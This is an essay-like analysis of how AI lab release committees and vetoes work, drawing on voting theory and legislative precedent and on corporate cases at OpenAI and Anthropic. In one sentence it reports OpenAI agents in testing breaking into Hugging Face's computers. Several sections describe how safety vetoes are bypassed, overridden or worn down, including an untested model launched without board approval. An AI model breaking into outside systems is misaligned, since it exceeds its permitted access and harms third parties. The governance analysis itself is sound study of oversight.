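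District size seems to matter too. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that in Oregon between 1981 and 1986 it was the large districts that used low defaults to get more spending than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) found a similar division among 544 New York districts, where the small ones made proposals closer to the median voter's wishes. Officials in a small town may find it harder to ignore their neighbours. A release committee is smaller still and can talk to the executives directly, so executives may gain less from a low default there than officials do in a referendum.

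### What the US House never votes on

In the House of Representatives, the majority formally has the final say over whether a bill reaches the floor, as the critics of gatekeeping would expect. Committees look like gatekeepers because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House*, they can normally stop a bill by taking no action on it. But a majority of the House, 218 members, can sign a discharge petition to bring the bill to the floor.

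Cox and McCubbins reply in *Setting the Agenda* that formal rights of appeal seldom matter because using them takes too much time and effort. In their theory, the majority party controls the House mainly by deciding what comes to a vote. It does not need to force its members to vote against their own views.

Suppose a lab has ten rules about access to its models. Five are stricter than the median member of its board would like, and five are looser. An executive who controls the agenda schedules votes only on the five strict rules. The board considers each on its merits and moves it to the median member's preferred position. Every vote is fair and would appear so in the minutes, but every change loosens a rule, and the five rules that the board would have tightened stay as they are.

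As evidence, Cox and McCubbins note that the majority party is rarely "rolled", which here means that a bill passes although most of the party's members vote against it. *Describing the Data* counts only 41 such cases in the House between 1991 and 2018, or 0.6% of votes on final passage.

A party with most of the seats will usually be on the winning side even without agenda control, because it supplies many of the winning votes. Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, modelled a legislature whose members belong to parties in name only and vote purely on their own preferences. Even there, inferences from roll rates exaggerated the parties' influence. Patterson and Schwartz (2020), in *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, found that the observed rates are about what chance alone would produce.

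So the theory may be right, but low roll rates do little to confirm it. A better test would include the proposals that never reached a vote, though these are much less well documented. It is hard to judge a release committee by its record for the same reason. A committee that has never rejected a model may be so feared that nobody submits a dangerous one, or so weak that it approves everything.

Recent events suggest that appeals against a gatekeeper are difficult but can succeed. When Shepsle and Weingast wrote, a bill that reached the floor through a discharge petition almost never became law. According to Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule*, three recent ones have, including the act that ordered the release of the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gatekeepers who can block routine bills may be unable to block one that the public is following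 closely.

### Blocked unless approved, or released unless stopped

A lab could hold a model back until its committee approves, or release the model unless its committee objects. If the committee always reaches a decision and deciding takes no time or effort, these rules give the same result, because under both the committee compares releasing the model with holding it back.

But acting usually takes work, and a refusal can also lose a committee goodwill, so the default affects what the committee will accept. Suppose the committee favours level 3, holding back a release means level 0, and taking any formal action is as bad for the committee as moving two steps from its favourite. Under "blocked unless approved", doing nothing leaves it three steps away. It will approve a release only if the distance plus two is no more than three, so the highest level it will approve is 4. Under "released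 unless stopped", stopping the release is as bad for it as being five steps away (three for the distance and two for acting), so it will tolerate any level up to 8.

The European Union's Council and Parliament gained a power to veto the European Commission's secondary legislation in 2006. LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes* reports that they have been reluctant to use it. We can't tell from the low number of vetoes alone whether the Commission avoids measures they would reject or whether they find objecting too much trouble.

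Deadlock has the same effect as inaction, as in the EU's votes on genetically modified crops. The Commission proposes to approve a crop, and national governments vote on the proposal. Both accepting and rejecting it require a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more weight. If neither side gets one, the decision returns to the Commission.

In February 2014 the governments considered an insect-resistant maize known as 1507. Under the rules of the time, they had 352 votes together and needed 260 to approve or reject it.

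| Position | Countries | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 19 | 210 |
| In favour | 5 | 77 |
| Abstaining | 4 | 65 |

Almost four times as many countries opposed the maize as supported it, but they were 50 votes short of rejecting it. If the four abstainers had joined them, they would have had 275 votes, enough to reject it. The abstentions therefore helped prevent the proposal's rejection, though the governments may have seen them as neutral.

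The rules then called for the Commission to approve the maize, but it held back. A 2015 reform let countries ban approved crops on their own territory, which might have made approval easier to accept, but another round of votes in 2017 ended without a qualified majority on either side. The Commission did repeatedly approve crops imported for food and animal feed after similar deadlocks. In 2015 it acknowledged that a procedure meant to be exceptional had become the norm.

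A company that requires seven of nine votes either to release a model or to withhold it would face the same difficulty. A chief executive who decides whenever the board deadlocks will make most of the controversial decisions. Board members may prefer this, since they can avoid blame by abstaining.

### The joint-decision trap

In 1988 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the term *joint-decision trap* for a default that people cannot escape even when most of them dislike it. He compared West Germany, where the federal and state governments ran many programmes together, with the European Community. In both, central policy depended on the agreement of governments that each had a veto or came close to having one. If they failed to agree on a change, the existing policy continued.

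The argument depends on what happens when people fail to agree. If they are negotiating a new agreement, each remains free to act alone, but if they already have a common policy with no expiry date, they all remain bound by it. A unanimity rule that protected everyone's freedom at the start then protects an outdated policy, along with anyone who benefits from it. The participants cannot easily change the voting rule either, because those who would lose their vetoes must also consent.

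Five labs might agree on safety tests for their models and require unanimity to revise them. Two years later, the tests might no longer detect the most dangerous abilities, but a lab whose model passes them and would fail better ones could veto any revision. If the agreement expired instead, that lab would have to accept a new one or lose the assurance that its competitors were testing their models too. Expiry is also risky, because the labs might fail to agree and end up with no common tests.

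Scharpf thought such systems could avoid paralysis. Governments can trade concessions across issues, and they do better when they treat a question as a shared problem than when each bargains for its own advantage. Trading is harder for a body that deals with only one kind of decision, such as a safety committee.

### Why the default moves in AI

School budgets and crop approvals have fairly stable defaults. If Oregon's voters rejected a budget, the law set how much money the district would have. When a lab holds a model back, the consequences depend on what else is happening and can change without a vote.

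Competitors may release similar models. Suppose the scale now measures the public's total exposure to a dangerous ability, from any source, and a competitor's restricted release has already raised it to 2. A committee that favours 3 should now accept no more than 4, compared with 6 when the alternative was 0, because refusing now leaves exposure closer to the level it favours. But if the competitor has raised exposure to 8, the committee can no longer bring it anywhere near 3, whatever it decides about its own lab's model.

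A lab may keep using a model that it has not released, and an unreleased model can still do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers, for example, were still in testing. If internal use already carries as much risk as a restricted release at level 2, a committee that treats the default as 0 will concede too much. Internal use also makes it easier for the executives to wait, because the company gets some of the benefit while the public release is on hold. That weakens any committee whose main power is to delay.

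A model's capabilities can grow while the rules governing it stay the same. A committee might approve access for 2,000 customers, and the lab might later replace the model with a much stronger one under the same name. If the committee votes only on changes in access, it has no say over the upgrade, and its earlier approval applies by default to a model it never considered. Limiting each approval to a specific version or a measured level of ability would avoid this.

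A default that lasts can also make people more stubborn. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper analysed this problem in 2016 for groups whose circumstances change and whose latest decision stands until they agree on another. Suppose a lab's executives and its safety committee must both consent to any switch between r and g. Each month they share an estimate, v, of g's advantage over r that month. The committee values g at v − 1 and the executives at v + 1, so they agree on g if v is above 1 and on r if it is below −1.

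Next month will be the last, and v is equally likely to be 3, 0 or −3. If it is 3 or −3, the committee and the executives will agree whatever the default is. If it is 0, the committee will want r, the executives will want g, and the existing decision will stand. Starting that month at g instead of r therefore leaves the committee worse off by 1 with probability 1/3, an average loss of 1/3.

Now suppose that v is 1.2 this month and the default is r. Both sides would gain from a general release this month, the committee by 0.2. But the committee refuses, because it would lose 1/3 next month as a result. For the same reason, executives who already have g will not agree to return to r unless v is below −1⅓, although they would gain that month from returning whenever v is below −1. The two sides now disagree whenever v is between −1⅓ and 1⅓, rather than only between −1 and 1. With more months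 to come, this range grows further because each side expects the other to be stubborn too.

Dziuda and Loeper found that parties with nearly identical preferences can behave as if their preferences were far apart, and that very patient parties may stop agreeing altogether. As a remedy, they propose that decisions expire and the group return to a fixed default. If the general release in the example lapsed after a month, the committee would accept it and gain 0.2.

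Much then depends on the level to which an expired approval returns. If it returns to 0, the executives regain the advantage that officials had in Oregon. Customers who have built products on the model would lose it overnight, and to prevent that, the committee might renew a release it no longer likes. If the approval instead returns to vetted customers only, which is close to the committee's favourite level, the committee can refuse a renewal without ending all access.

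## Sign-off as a filter for mistakes

Members of a release board may all want to release safe models and hold back unsafe ones, yet still disagree because each sees only part of the evidence and sometimes misjudges it. In that case, requiring another signature can catch an unsafe model that the other reviewers missed, but the added reviewer may also wrongly block a safe one.

### Approval in series and in parallel

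The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of organising people who make errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two offices approve it one after the other. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other.

If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, it passes with probability p² in series, where both must approve, and 1 − (1 − p)² in parallel, where one approval is enough. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree, so choosing between the arrangements means deciding whether projects with mixed reviews should pass.

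Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each passes 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 99.9% |

If 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, requiring three approvals instead of two prevents about 10 unsafe releases and holds back about 219 more safe models. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is at least 23 times as bad as holding back a safe model. Releasing a model with a minor flaw probably isn't that bad, but releasing one that could help someone start a pandemic almost certainly is.

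In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), a simple majority is best if reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and accepting every project without review would bring neither gain nor loss on average. The threshold should be higher if reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and bad projects are common enough or cause large enough losses. The Nakamura number, which measures protection against cycles, does not depend on any of these factors.

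A larger committee should require more approvals, but the number required should grow more slowly than the committee. If six approvals were enough, nine independent reviewers with the same error rates would pass 0.3% of unsafe models and 99.2% of safe ones, both better than with unanimity among three. Requiring all nine to approve would stop virtually every unsafe model, but also 61% of the safe ones.

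Reviewing in series saves work because later reviewers can skip models that an earlier reviewer has rejected. With three reviewers in series, an unsafe model would need an average of 1.24 reviews and a safe one 2.71, whereas a committee always does three reviews.

But reviewers may change their standards when the arrangement changes. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in parallel are stricter, because nobody will recheck their approvals and someone else may already have rejected the project. Reviewers in series can be more lenient because a colleague also checks each project. A lab that adds a second signature should therefore expect the first reviewer to relax a little, so it cannot predict the result from that reviewer's past error rate.

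### Shared blind spots

These figures all assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the three reviewers rely on the same tests, which cannot detect the danger in 10% of unsafe models. All three pass those models. Each also independently passes one in nine of the other unsafe models, so each still passes 20% of unsafe models overall.

Unanimity now lets through 10.1% of unsafe models instead of 0.8%, and a two-of-three rule lets through 13.1%. If the reviewers still judge safe models independently, unanimity holds back as many safe models as before. The third signature is then worth requiring only if an unsafe release is at least about 74 times as bad as holding back a safe model, up from 23 times. Adding reviewers would not help much, because even a hundred would pass every model with the hidden danger.

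### Committees of AI reviewers

Companies increasingly use panels of AI models to review code and check answers, and these panels let researchers measure how often reviewers err on the same items. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gave 28 language models four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked maths solutions, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. About half the items were bad. Each model voted four times on whether to approve each item, for a total of 174,384 votes.

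They then estimated how strongly each pair of models' errors correlated, separately for good and bad items. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent. For pairs of openly available models from different families, the average was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, though some pairs were noticeably more likely to err together on bad items.

Asking the same model repeatedly was almost useless, since the median correlation between its answers was 1.00. Using models from different families did not clearly help either, since Li and Hai could not distinguish same-family pairs from mixed-family pairs after allowing for the models' abilities and the task. A lab therefore can't assume that reviewers from three developers will give three independent opinions.

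Correlated errors limit how accurate even a huge panel can be. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the majority of an infinitely large panel is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. With the same correlation, the three release reviewers would unanimously pass about 6.4% of unsafe models, eight times as many as if their errors were independent. They would also pass about 80% of safe models instead of 72.9%.

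The best threshold depends on κ, which Li and Hai define as the ratio of bad proposals to good ones, multiplied by how many times worse it is to approve a bad proposal than to reject a good one. As κ rises, the best threshold rises or stays the same. They give deployment gates and safety reviews as cases where κ is far above 1. The analysis therefore favours strict thresholds there, but it does not give one threshold for every panel.

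To test this, they estimated error rates from half of the items and used them to choose thresholds for the other half. Choosing thresholds to suit the stakes, while assuming that errors were independent, reduced losses by 12.9% compared with simple majority. Allowing for correlation increased the reduction to 15.7% and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. On these tasks, suiting the threshold to the stakes mattered more than modelling the correlation.

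The highest κ they tested was 4. If one model in ten is unsafe, a κ of 4 means counting an unsafe release as 36 times as bad as holding back a safe model, and a catastrophe could be far worse. Their method also needs many past cases with known answers, which a release board doesn't have.

Li and Hai also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight of nine reviewers. This can happen if reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Independent reviewers of a good proposal will often include one who mistakenly objects, so unanimity may suggest that all nine missed the same thing. The measured averages were close, so this is a reason to be cautious about particular panels, not to distrust unanimity in general.

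### Voting as if your vote decides

Reviewers who share an aim may still have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that under this rule a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

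Under a unanimity rule, a vote to acquit changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who leans towards acquittal may therefore reason that if all the others think the defendant is guilty, they are probably right.

The three release reviewers face the same problem. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one. On that evidence alone, a reviewer who finds a problem would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 47%. But an objection matters only if both colleagues approve, and if they vote according to what they found, their approvals lower the chance to 4%. Holding the model back is worthwhile only if the chance is above 9%, so the reviewer approves the model.

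If every doubtful reviewer approved, approvals would carry no information, and a doubtful reviewer would have reason to object. In equilibrium, doubtful reviewers therefore approve 13% of the time on a panel of three and 67% of the time on a panel of nine.

| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed |
|---|---|---|
| All three, each voting on their own evidence | 0.8% | 72.9% |
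| All three, voting strategically | 2.9% | 76.2% |
| All nine, each voting on their own evidence | Almost none | 38.7% |
| All nine, voting strategically | 6.3% | 73.9% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 99.2% |

Under the six-of-nine rule, these reviewers have no reason to vote against their own evidence. When they vote strategically under unanimity, they let through about twenty times as many unsafe models as under the six-of-nine rule, and they also hold back far more safe ones.

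The result depends on the stakes. With three reviewers, the temptation disappears if an unsafe release is at least 23 times as bad as holding back a safe model, and unanimity becomes better than two of three at the same point. With nine reviewers, an unsafe release must be at least about 190,000 times as bad for the temptation to disappear. Unanimity therefore suits a small panel guarding against a very serious danger much better than a large panel dealing with ordinary risks.

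*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants did vote to convict when their own information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory's prediction, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings by assuming that people sometimes vote by mistake. One mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a unanimous conviction, so such mistakes probably helped protect innocent defendants. The experiment supports the worry that reviewers will suppress their doubts, but not the stronger claim that unanimity lets through more of the errors it is supposed to prevent.

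Discussion before the vote can remove the problem. If the three reviewers share everything they have found and agree on how to weigh the two kinds of error, they will vote the same way, whatever the threshold. This works less well if they disagree about the stakes. A reviewer who is more worried than the others about an unsafe release has a reason to exaggerate a finding, and colleagues who expect this may discount a real one. Discussion can also spread one reviewer's mistake to the others. A board could reduce that risk by having each reviewer write down an assessment before hearing from the rest.

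When members disagree about the aim itself, misreporting is harder to prevent. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that choose a single winner from members' rankings. If at least three options can win and members may hold any ranking, either one member always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

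A board choosing between no release, a restricted release and a general release therefore cannot rule out strategic voting by adjusting thresholds or vetoes, unless it makes one member a dictator. The theorem has an exception when members' preferences are single-peaked on a scale of caution and the board adopts the median of their favourites, because then nobody gains by misreporting.

### The lone releaser and the lone blocker

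Sometimes nobody has designed the approval process. Suppose five labs independently discover how to build the same dangerous tool, and any of them can publish the method. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one will publish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the most optimistic one makes the decision, and a harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows.

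They argue that someone in this position should give weight to what the others think, for instance by consulting them or following the majority. A lab could also ask what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. Suppose again that one in ten such discoveries is unsafe, and that each lab would approve 90% of safe ones. If four labs have independently decided against publishing and the fifth thinks the method is safe, there is about a 99% chance that it is unsafe.

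The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one party can block. If all five labs had to approve a safe method, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would wrongly object. If four labs independently approved a method and the fifth objected, the odds that the method was unsafe would be only about one in 460.

One good reason to still treat the two cases differently is that only publication is irreversible. Another is that the calculation assumes the other four judged independently. If they all relied on the same test, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and the objector may be the only person who has looked beyond that test. A lone objector should therefore explain the objection so that the others can check it, rather than give way.

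### Evidence from the applicant

Release reviewers usually rely on the same tests, and the company seeking their approval often decides which tests to run and when to stop. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani modelled this situation, with drug approval as their main application. In their model, an applicant pays for research and reveals the results to an evaluator. The evaluator wants to approve only good products, but the applicant wants approval either way.

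Suppose a committee starts out 90% confident that a model is safe and will approve it at 95%. If testing is almost free, the lab can keep testing until the committee's confidence reaches 95% or the tests show that the model is unsafe. Honest evidence can raise or lower the committee's confidence, but the average must stay at 90%. Confidence in the rejected models is zero, so the share of models approved, multiplied by 95%, must equal 90%. The committee therefore approves about 947 of every 1,000 models, and about 47 of those (5%) are unsafe.

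So nearly half of the 100 unsafe models get through, although nobody has falsified or hidden a result. The lab stopped testing as soon as it had just enough evidence to persuade the committee. Requiring more signatures would not help, because other committees with the same standard would see the same results and approve too.

The committee could commit in advance to a higher standard. At 99%, it would approve about 909 models, of which about nine would be unsafe. But real testing takes money and time, and if the standard is too demanding, the lab may abandon a safe model. A committee that doesn't pay for the tests may ask for too many. Henry and Ottaviani found that giving the applicant control can be best overall when research is expensive enough. Tests are usually cheap compared with training a frontier model, but the delay they cause may be expensive.

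A committee can also weaken the lab's control by ordering its own tests. An outside reviewer who has access to the model and can choose which tests to run may catch a danger that the lab's tests miss, so adding one is likely to help more than adding another signature to the lab's report.

### Could anyone have stopped it?

A well-chosen threshold can keep the error rate low and still leave nobody able to prevent a particular mistake. To check for this, Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, map a process as a series of choices and follow every route to a harmful outcome. A person is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the route, they could have guaranteed that no harm would follow, whatever the others did. A process has *k-oversight* if every possible harmful outcome has at least k people responsible for it.

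If a release needs three signatures, each signatory can prevent it by refusing, so the process has 3-oversight. If the three reviewers instead vote in turn and two approvals are enough, nobody is responsible when the first two approve an unsafe model. The first reviewer could not have guaranteed that the release would be blocked, because the other two might both have approved it. The second could not either, because the third might have cast the deciding vote. The two-of-three rule therefore lacks even 1-oversight, although it makes few errors when the reviewers are independent.

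Mohsen and Naumov proved that if some division of the choices among people achieves k-oversight, then k people are enough to achieve it. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. In the two-of-three vote, the algorithm would divide the three votes between two people. One would cast the first vote, and also the second if the first was against release. The other would cast the rest. Each would then in effect have a veto, because either could make sure that the model never got two approvals.

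The method is meant mainly for teams of AI agents that check one another's work, where 2-oversight protects against one faulty agent. The same check could help a lab find decisions that nobody has the power to stop. But it measures only what people can do and assumes they know which choices lead to harm, so a committee with a veto passes the check even if the lab has shown it misleading test results.

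The map must also include every route to harm. Releases at OpenAI have 2-oversight because the chief executive and the safety committee can each stop them. But a map that covered only releases would miss the Hugging Face attack.

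## How vetoes are overridden, avoided or worn down

A release veto works only while the rule granting it stays in force, its holder can bear the consequences of using it, and the model is submitted to the holder for approval. An opponent can attack any of these conditions or offer the holder something in exchange for consent. Legislators have done all of this many times, and there are already some examples at AI companies.

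### Voting on the rule itself

Riker argued in 1980 that people who keep losing under a rule will eventually try to change it. He called institutions "congealed tastes". If majorities can cycle among policies, they can also cycle among the rules for choosing policies, though more slowly because rules are harder to change.

Suppose a board needs seven of its nine votes to release a model but only five to change its own rules. Five members who want a release can lower the threshold to five and then release the model, so the real threshold is five.

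In 2004 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied which voting thresholds would survive a vote to change them. They called a threshold *self-stable* if no alternative could win the number of votes it requires for its own replacement. Suppose three members of the board think a release should need five votes, two think six and four think seven, and each prefers thresholds closer to their favourite.

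| Current threshold | Strongest alternative | Members who prefer the alternative | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | No |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | No |

Under simple majority, this board would vote to replace its own rule, because six members want a stricter one. It would also replace a threshold of eight, because every member finds that too strict. Barberà and Jackson proved that some groups have no self-stable threshold, but that a stable arrangement always exists if the group can set a separate threshold for changing its rules. If this board required seven votes to change any rule, simple majority would survive, because only six members want to replace it.

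A separate threshold for rule changes helps only if members can't get around that threshold too. Under the US Senate's written rules, ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. In November 2013 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, asserted that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, although the rules required 60 votes. The presiding officer rejected this, as the written rule required. The Senate then overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48, which took only a simple majority. The new interpretation became binding without any change to the text of the rules.

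Republicans used the same manoeuvre in 2017 to include Supreme Court nominees, and the next four justices all won confirmation with fewer than 60 votes. Both times, the majority kept the 60-vote threshold for legislation. Barberà and Jackson's model may explain this restraint, because in it people judge a rule by how often they expect it to help or hurt them later, and senators know that they may soon be in the minority. Such restraint is probably weaker in a company, because a chief executive who wants to remove a safety threshold rarely expects to need its protection.

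### Who can override Anthropic's trust

Anthropic deliberately made it possible to override its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors. In 2023 the lawyers who helped design the trust described three ways to change its powers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the powers without the trustees' consent.

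Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", while Fortune (2026) calls it a "kill switch". Anthropic justified it on the grounds that the trust was experimental. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board, because the company would have more experience with the trust and the stakes would be higher.

The failsafe lets shareholders override the trust, which is supposed to balance their financial interests against everyone else's. An investor could in principle buy enough shares to reach the threshold, install managers who cared more about profit, and sell the shares after their price rose. A few large shareholders could also coordinate to reach the threshold more easily than thousands of small ones could.

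If an override now needed a supermajority in a general shareholder vote, the new share structure would make it harder. The founders control 50.1% of that vote, so outside investors could never succeed without them. The founders would also need outside support. They would have to win a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and 70% of them to reach an 85% threshold.

But the 2023 terms may not have survived the company's stock market listing. In early October 2026 loops found no provision in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajority votes from several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Later that month Bilanz also reported, in an article from the Wall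 Street Journal, that the trust's terms were undisclosed.

In the S-1 it filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the company's directors. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and one may be the employees' limited votes, which Popular AI describes as covering "specified protections".

If the founders can overrule the trust only with the employees' support, as Mowshowitz's reading suggests, the employees can veto the attempt. That is safer than letting the founders act alone, but the employees work for a company the founders run, and many presumably own shares in it. Their views may be so close to the founders' that requiring their consent adds little protection.

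Anthropic has also planned for the trust's special share to disappear, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. If somebody not committed to the company's mission acquired the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose. Once most founders have left and the founders' own special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. An outsider who won every contested seat on a board of seven would then need two rounds of elections to gain a majority, so the staggered terms could delay a takeover but not prevent it.

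The trust can also weaken without any formal override. Trustees serve one-year terms, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees. The company can refuse a request for information if answering would breach customers' confidentiality or take clearly unreasonable effort. Of the five original trustees, only Neil Shah remained by October 2026. Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May, and five months later the trust had not named a replacement for his seat. Nothing suggests that anyone forced these departures.

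### Threatening to leave

Under Article 49.3 of the French constitution, a prime minister can declare that a bill will pass unless the National Assembly votes the government out. Élisabeth Borne did this in March 2023 with a pension reform that seemed likely to lose an ordinary vote. Members who disliked the reform but feared a political crisis could no longer reject the reform without risking a crisis. The main motion of no confidence won 278 votes, nine short of the 287 it needed.

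OpenAI's staff put its board in a similar position in November 2023. The nonprofit's board then had six members, including Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The other four directors dismiss Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also remove Brockman as chair, and he resigns from the company. |
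| Sunday 19 November | Talks about Altman's return fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. Most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them unless the board resigns. |
| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. |

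Fortune reported that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Neither staff nor investors had a vote on Altman's dismissal, and the directors kept their legal power over it throughout. But the directors presumably ranked an OpenAI without Altman first, an OpenAI with Altman second, and an OpenAI with no staff last. The staff's letter threatening to leave made the directors' first choice unavailable. The threat was credible because Microsoft was offering jobs and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much the same work there. The staff also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

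The directors did get some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had found the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not result from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

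Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, trust and safety are hard to separate, because a board that can't believe its chief executive can't judge whether the company's models are safe.

A board may still be able to stop an AI company, although the crisis is often cited as proof that none can. The directors tried to remove a popular chief executive without warning and without giving the staff a detailed explanation. Employees have far less to accept when a single model is delayed, which is consistent with Zico Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted the safety committee's two requests for delay. A committee that blocked a flagship model for a year might meet resistance, especially if the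 delay reduced the value of employees' shares.

### Launching without asking

In 2022 a joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve major models before their public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but then confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version of it and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

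According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 account of the Altman crisis, an OpenAI director learned about the Indian tests from an employee, because Altman had not mentioned them to OpenAI's board. Kokotajlo believed that the joint safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. The company that wanted to proceed never had to overrule the safety board, because it ran what it could regard as a small trial and left the board to decide whether to interrupt tests already under way.

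Presidents often get round a legislature by acting first. In early 2019 Donald Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a border wall and Congress approved $1.375 billion. Trump declared a national emergency to spend other funds on the wall. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds needed. Opponents of the wall, who before the declaration only had to withhold money, now needed a supermajority in both chambers. The political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell argued in 1999 that this ability to act first is a large part of presidential power.

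A small unauthorised launch does not always help the company, however. Suppose executives who favour level 9 on the 0-to-10 access scale can start a "test" at any level without permission, and a safety committee that favours 3 can block further increases but can't end the test. The test then becomes the default, and a default closer to the committee's preferred level weakens the executives' bargaining position. With the model at 0, the committee would have accepted up to 6, but with a test at 2 it accepts no more than 4, so the executives end up worse off than if they had asked first. They gain only if they can describe a launch above 6 as a test, or if a smaller test gives them something else, such as data or happy customers who would complain if it ended. A company that wants its committee's veto to work should therefore define a release by how many outsiders can use the model and what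 they can do with it, whatever the launch is called.

A board might also want a way round a committee that blocks too much. Members of the US House can use a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill held up in committee, though they have been reluctant to do so. Only four Republicans signed the 2025 petition to release the Epstein files, against the wishes of their party's leaders, yet the House then passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. Evidently, many members who would not help force the vote were also unwilling to vote no in public.

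A company could similarly let a majority of its board take over the decision on a model if the safety committee had failed to make one. This would prevent the committee from blocking a model by not deciding. But if the board could also take over after the committee had refused to approve a model, the committee could only delay it.

### Selling consent

A veto holder may be able to demand concessions in return for not using the veto. The political scientist Nolan McCarty analysed this in 2000 with models in which legislators divide a fixed sum and one of them has a veto. For example, suppose the heads of safety, product and research must divide a lab's computing power. In each round, one of the three, chosen at random, proposes a division. A proposal needs two votes, including safety's. If it fails, they try again, but the same agreement is worth only a fraction δ as much one round later.

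Let v be the share that safety can expect at the start and w the share that each of the others can expect, so that v + 2w = 1. When safety makes the proposal, it can win one colleague's vote by offering δw and keep the rest. When either of the others proposes, they must offer safety δv. Each is equally likely to propose, so:

v = ⅓(1 − δw) + ⅔δv, which gives v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

| Value of waiting one round (δ) | Safety's expected share | Each of the others |
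|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 2% |

Without a veto, each of the three parties would expect a third of the value. Safety has an advantage because it can choose between two partners when it proposes, while the others always need safety's agreement. This advantage grows as the parties become more willing to wait. Safety gains nothing from its veto if delay would destroy the whole value of an agreement, because it then has to accept almost any offer.

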